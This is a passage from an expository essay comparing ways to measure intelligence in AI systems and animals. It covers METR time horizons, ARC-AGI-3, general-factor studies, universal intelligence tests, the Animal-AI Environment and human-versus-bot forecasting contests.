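But people chose the 18 dimensions, and the levels describe demands that people can recognise and put into words. A model may still fail a question that seems to need no special skill, for reasons that no rubric covers. The scales also leave Chilson and Schwitzgebel's question open, because anyone who wants to reduce the profile to one number has to decide how much weight to give chemistry relative to logic.

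### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, a scale that is easier to explain to people outside the field. Its tasks mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and records how long the successful attempts take. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or completion times from quality checks. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts each model's chance of success from the human time. A model's "50%-time horizon" is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

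This does not measure how far into the future the model's goals extend or how long the model takes to do the tasks. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

METR's figure for GPT-5, released in 2025, was about two hours and 17 minutes. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model, and something else must explain why the model succeeds consistently on some tasks and fails consistently on others of similar length.

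The choice of 50 per cent can matter too. The following models are invented, and the second column shows how steeply each one's odds of success fall with every doubling of task length:

| Model | Slope per doubling | 50%-time horizon | 80%-time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 3 hours | 36 minutes |
| Q | 1.2 | 2 hours | 54 minutes |

P has a longer horizon than Q at a 50 per cent success rate but a shorter one at 80 per cent. METR finds that its measures at these two rates have followed very similar trends, so reversals like this haven't changed the overall finding of rapid growth. They could still change the order of two particular models.

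By early 2026, even METR's enlarged collection had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do (METR, 2026). When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Several generations of stronger models have followed, so this scale can no longer separate the leading ones well. The cylinder test likewise could not separate the ravens and chimpanzees that had perfect scores.

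METR is cautious about applying its results to other work. Its tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer aims. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. It expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid tasks. The time a person needs for a task is a natural unit for an employer, but it would be an odd one for ranking honeybees, since no human could find a clover patch from a bee's dance, however long they had.

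### Efficiency in learning something new

All three scales measure what a system can already do. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so measuring it requires a different kind of test. A model that has read thousands of solved chemistry problems may do well on the next one without learning anything during the exam.

Chollet published his first benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), with the definition in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. The puzzles rely on ideas that young children have, such as objects and counting, so that specialised knowledge should give little advantage.

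The current version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It puts the system in unfamiliar environments that resemble simple video games, where the system has to act to discover how they work and what the goal is. The scoring compares the number of actions the system uses with the number people need. The test is closer to Legg and Hutter's model than most benchmarks are, because the system learns the goal from its environment and loses points for learning slowly.

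GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark in September 2026. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, it was more efficient than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation called the result a meaningful step change in how efficiently a model learns.

The same model scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The higher score came with OpenAI's own harness. Willison explains that this harness carries the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. The run with OpenAI's harness cost about 19,000 dollars, compared with 26,000 for the run with the standard one.

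The 37-point gap comes from differences in elicitation. The 99.9 per cent figure seems the better measure of what the model can learn, because a learner that loses its notes between moves is handicapped. The lower figure, from the standard harness, is fairer for comparing companies' models, because other developers cannot use OpenAI's harness. Colombo and Scarf would add that a system that learns well under many conditions is more flexible than one that needs a particular set-up.

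The ARC-AGI-3 score also doesn't fully measure efficiency as Chollet defines it, because his definition accounts for everything a system brings to a task, including its earlier experience. The score counts the actions taken in the new environment, but not the enormous amount of text and practice that went into training the model, nor how much it computes between actions. If a raven and an AI agent both mastered a level in 40 moves, they would rank equal even if the agent had practised on a million similar games. The designers mainly guard against this by making the environments unfamiliar, but it is hard to know how unfamiliar any puzzle is to a system trained on so much.

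Near-perfect scores make it hard to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from later models. The ARC Prize Foundation says that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the world.

### A general factor in AI scores

If models that do well on one benchmark do well on most others, the choice of benchmark matters less. Several researchers have looked for a general factor in AI systems, using statistical methods already applied to people and mice.

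*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another. A single factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in their scores, about twice the figure typical for people. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that scores on 12 tests were positively correlated across 591 models, and asked in their title whether this indicated general intelligence or "achievement" of the kind school exams measure.

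Other studies have found more than one factor. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the scores better than one. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a large general component and a second one that he named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. Models with high scores on this second component were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics.

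Differences in scale could produce much of a factor that accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in scores, even if no single ability lies behind them all. A larger model trained on more text will tend to know more law and more chemistry, even if knowing law doesn't help it with chemistry. Suppose scale accounts for half of the variation on each of ten tasks, and the tasks have nothing else in common. Every pair of tasks will then correlate at 0.5, and the first principal component will account for 55 per cent of the variation. These correlations would disappear among models of equal scale.

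A psychologist who tested children aged five to fifteen would get a similar result, because older children do better at nearly everything. Psychologists avoid this by comparing children of the same age. AI systems vary far more than children do, since some have had thousands of times as much training as others.

Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between a model's size and its score on the general factor, so size accounts for about a quarter of the variation in that factor. However, size is an incomplete measure of scale, because two models of the same size can have had very different amounts of training.

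Shared training data may account for some of the rest. Developers collect much of their text from the same parts of the internet, and many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals. A sample of a thousand models copied from ten originals is therefore closer to ten independent subjects than to a thousand.

Developers also work on all the well-known benchmarks at once. A company that spends heavily on improving its coding scores is likely to do the same for mathematics, and the two will rise together even if the improvements are unrelated. A model's manner of answering can also make its scores on different tests rise or fall together. A model that often ignores the requested format, gives up early or declines when unsure will lose points on many tests, just as a timid mouse does badly in every unfamiliar test box.

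The general factor may still be real. Training on a wide range of text may well produce methods of reasoning that help with many tasks, and models may acquire these methods through scale. The correlations alone fit both explanations. To distinguish between them, researchers could train models of equal scale on different data, or improve a model at one task and see whether it gets better at others that share no content with it.

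### Tasks that people chose

Whatever explains the correlations, these measures rank AI systems on tasks that people chose, most of which people find useful. The Artificial Analysis index gives knowledge work, coding, science and general questions a quarter of the weight each. Its tests are mainly in English text. The firm measures speech and other languages separately, and has a separate trial benchmark for robotics. On the robotics benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75, the reverse of their order in the index.

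Even within the index, the order at the top depends on small decisions about weighting. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 per cent of the score, and not guessing counts for another 5. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 62 overall and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, but Carbon has a hallucination rate of only 11 per cent. If the firm doubled the weight on not guessing and shrank the others in proportion, Carbon would lead by about 61.5 to 60.9. A hospital whose staff had no time to check a model's answers might reasonably choose the larger weight, while a mathematician who could verify every proof by computer might set it to zero.

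## The same tests given to different kinds of agent

Most animal tests compare species with one another, and most benchmarks compare only AI systems. Ranking a chimpanzee against a program would require giving both the same test.

### A test for any agent

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to design a test that would work for people, other animals, machines and even extraterrestrials, at any level of ability and any speed. They called it an "anytime" test because a tester could stop at any moment and have an estimate of the subject's intelligence, which would be more accurate the longer the test had run.

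Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adapted Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence into a test that uses a small sample of environments. Ordinary IQ tests were unsuitable because fairly simple programs built for the purpose had already scored reasonably well on some of them. Each environment in the sample has to distinguish between agents and respond quickly to what they do. The test adjusts its difficulty to the agent's level to avoid wasting time on environments that are far too easy or too hard.

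In one of their examples, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and presses one of three buttons. It gets a banana if the button matches the cell, and the ball then appears in a cell at random. A program could play the same game, but the tester would have to change nearly everything except the rules:

| | Chimpanzee | Program | How this could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | Sees a ball | Receives a symbol for the cell | The chimpanzee may not look, but the program can't miss the symbol |
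| Actions | Presses a button | Outputs a symbol | The chimpanzee may favour the nearest button |
| Reward | A banana | The number 1 | The chimpanzee may get full |
| Speed | Seconds per round | Thousands of rounds per second | The program gets far more practice in an hour |

Even the difficulty of the rule may differ between the two agents. If each button is directly below its cell, a chimpanzee that reaches towards the ball will soon find the answer. The program receives symbols with no positions, so it has to consider all 27 ways to assign a button to each of three cells.

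Speed can reverse the order. Suppose that both agents press at random until they learn the rule and then always get it right. The chimpanzee plays a round every ten seconds and needs 60 rounds to learn, while the program plays 1,000 rounds a second and needs 3,000:

| Correct choices | Chimpanzee | Program |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 rounds | 33% | 33% |
| First 360 rounds | 89% | 33% |
| First hour | 89% | 99.9% |

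The chimpanzee wins if the tester counts rounds but loses to the program if the tester counts hours. A tester who stops after 30 rounds will have an estimate for each but will see no difference between them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe versions of their test that account for time and others that ignore it, so a tester still has to choose.

### People against Q-learning

Insa Cabrera (2011) tested an early prototype in a master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, by giving the same generated environments to people and to Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm.

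Q-learning keeps a table estimating how much reward, immediate and later, each action will lead to in each situation. Suppose opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room where the best action is worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the table's value for opening the door will gradually approach 9. The algorithm has no built-in information about doors, and it has to learn each situation separately.

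*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, by Shane Legg and Joel Veness, describes trials in which people did no better than Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The environments had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and the places that gave reward or punishment moved along a fixed random path.

Insa Cabrera wanted to check whether the gap in scores between people and the algorithm matched the expected gap in intelligence. The prototype failed this check. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments caused this, because simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Knowledge of objects, causes and other people is useless in a set of nine randomly connected states. The people, unlike Q-learning, may also have been bored or confused by the display.

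If researchers discard every test that people don't win, people will come first because of how the researchers chose the tests. Here, though, other evidence points to a fault in the test. People can cook, read and repair bicycles, and a small table of rewards can't, so a test that covered a wide range of environments should have shown a gap. The tie suggests that this one covered a narrow range. Checking a test this way would be much harder with a person and a current AI system, because there is no agreed answer to compare the result with.

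### Universal intelligence by random sampling

Legg and Veness proposed a different way to make universal intelligence practical. Nobody can calculate every environment's complexity, so a practical test needs a substitute. Even a rough substitute can be very slow to compute. One earlier test had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single program 15 symbols long.

They avoided the calculation by writing programs at random, one bit at a time, and using each program as an environment. A particular program of 10 bits comes up once in 1,024 attempts on average, and one of 11 bits comes up half as often. Simpler environments therefore appear more often, so an agent's score is its average reward, with no added weighting.

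The programs were written in a tiny language with eight instructions, such as "add one" and "move right", plus one that produces a random symbol. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for too long. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent that acted at random, or ignored reward like the tile collector, would average zero.

Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 programs. In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the order they expected. The random agent came last, followed by a learner that tracked only the average reward for each action, then three versions of Q-learning, and an approximation of AIXI came first. In shorter runs, the AIXI approximation lost its advantage because it learned slowly, while the others kept their order. The ranking depended on when the test stopped, as it did with the quick agent and the explorer.

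The agents ranked in the same order after several small changes to the language, which is some reassurance about the choice of reference machine. But Legg and Veness tried only one basic language, and all the agents except the random one were programs that pursue reward. No person or animal took the test. Once the environment programs reached 30 symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible even to Legg and Veness, so people might have done as badly on this test as they did in the comparison with Q-learning.

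### Animal tests in a virtual arena

Researchers who wanted to compare people, animals and machines later turned from random programs to tasks that animals can solve. The Animal-AI Environment, first released in 2019, is a video game that recreates experiments from comparative psychology. The player moves around a walled arena and collects green and yellow "fruit". Red fruit and "lava" end the attempt, and the player loses points over time. The game's main test set has 300 tasks, each in three versions. Some tasks require the player to go around a transparent barrier, remember fruit that rolled behind a wall, or push or pull objects to get fruit that is out of reach.

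This removes some of the problems with bodies, since a child and a program both control the same ball. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, compared children aged six to ten with agents from a 2019 competition, using 40 of the tasks. The developers of the agents knew which objects could appear but had not seen the tasks. Many conditions still differed:

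| | Children | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number compared | 52 | 30 |
| How they learned the goal | A two-minute video and practice rounds | Mostly from rewards in training, with some hand-written rules |
| Controls | Arrow keys in a web browser | Direct commands |
| Time allowed | Twice as long | Standard limit |
| Incentive | £5 to the family for taking part | Reward during training |
| Average score, out of 1 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

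The researchers left out any child or agent that failed too many of the four easiest tasks. This removed seven of the 59 children who finished and 24 of the 54 agents with complete results, so it probably made the agents look better as a group.

Children and agents did about equally well at finding food in the open and at choosing between foods they could see. The children did significantly better on each of the other eight levels, although both groups did badly at using tools. At least six children solved each task, so every task was possible with a keyboard.

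The agents' errors suggest that some had learned narrow habits. When the walls, floor and ceiling changed colour, their scores fell sharply on a task that only required going to the food. A lack of motivation does not easily explain the drop, because the food and its reward had not changed.

Motivation is harder to rule out as an explanation for the children's results. In one task, a green fruit rolls down a ramp, followed by two yellow ones. Taking the green fruit ends the attempt, so the player should wait and collect the yellow ones first. The average child did badly, but an agent called ironbar succeeded. Some children may not have worked out the best order, and others may not have cared about a few extra points, since the payment was for taking part.

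When Voudouris and colleagues sorted the children into two groups by their patterns of scores, a child's group was related to how often the child played games with a joystick, but not to age. Game experience was therefore a contextual variable, like a rat's eyesight in a test with coloured objects.

The two best agents had almost the same average score but different strengths. Ironbar averaged 0.490 and Trrrrr 0.488, and each did better than about 22 per cent of the children overall. At finding food in the open, ironbar was at the 97th percentile of the children and Trrrrr at the 46th, but on simple choices ironbar was at the 38th and Trrrrr at the 72nd. Ironbar did better on five of the ten levels and Trrrrr on four. In the full competition, which used all 900 versions of the tasks, Trrrrr came first and ironbar second.

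### Newer agents in the arena

In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) tested more agents on all 900 versions. One used Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and had done very well in Minecraft. Another used PPO, a common algorithm that makes small adjustments to an agent's behaviour. Both trained for 25 million steps, and their training included one version of every task in the test.

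Despite this, Dreamer-v3 would have come only 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition. A simple set of hand-written rules would have come 27th, an agent acting at random 60th, and PPO 61st. Yet the winner, Trrrrr, and the runner-up, ironbar, both used customised versions of PPO. Their developers designed the training programmes themselves, and Trrrrr practised for 70 million steps. We can therefore infer little from PPO's rank about what an agent built on PPO can learn.

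A separate experiment shows how training can affect test results. The agent had to press a button to make food appear and then collect it. PPO never learned to press the button when it always started from a random place. It learned to solve some versions of the task when Voudouris and colleagues first placed it right in front of the button, where it was likely to press it by accident, and then gradually moved it further away. Animal trainers use the same method. PPO was still no better than chance on the full task, while Dreamer-v3 learned with or without the easier stages.

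Language models also need a different interface, because they produce text and the arena requires movements. Mecattaf and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested models that can interpret images as well as text. The models could do some of the tasks without special training, but children did better. The best models are now far ahead of those tested, so the result doesn't show how current models would compare with children.

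### Forecasters with one agreed goal

Comparing different kinds of agent is easier when they all have the same goal. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly gives professional forecasters and AI "bots" the same questions, such as whether a company will file to sell its shares by a certain date. Both groups try to assign a high probability to what actually happens.

In the summer 2026 comparison, ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. To see how small this is, take a yes-or-no question whose answer turns out to be yes. The score is:

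bots' score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

The professionals would lead by 0.26 points if they gave 60.16 per cent when the bots gave 60 per cent. In the second quarter of 2025, they led by 20 points, which is about the same as giving 60 per cent when the bots gave 49 per cent.

The summer gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this does not prove that the teams are equally good. In the spring, when the professionals led by 1.25 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, so a comparison of that size could easily miss a real difference of a point or two.

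The scoring rule is what makes even this ranking possible. It puts every question on the same scale, so nobody has to decide how much an election is worth compared with a petrol price. It also rewards honesty. Someone who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely but says 90 per cent will lose about 15 points per question on average. A bold forecaster therefore gains nothing by guessing confidently, unlike a model on a benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers. (Someone who cares only about finishing first might still gamble.)

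The ranking also depends on how the organisers form the teams. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four professionals came ahead of every bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the ten best and trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question.

Other contests have given somewhat different results. AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in a Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has probably tied with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

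The contestants also work under different conditions. In the spring comparison, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. The scoring rule counts only accuracy, but someone who needs a hundred forecasts by tomorrow might rank the bots well ahead because of their speed.

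Even within forecasting, the tie covers a limited range of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but accuracy about next month may well be a poor guide to accuracy about the next decade. The contestants are also specialists. Metaculus chose the professionals for their forecasting records, and developers built many of the bots for these tournaments. A bot that ties with the professionals may be unable to find fruit behind a wall, and the tournaments can't test a raven that can.
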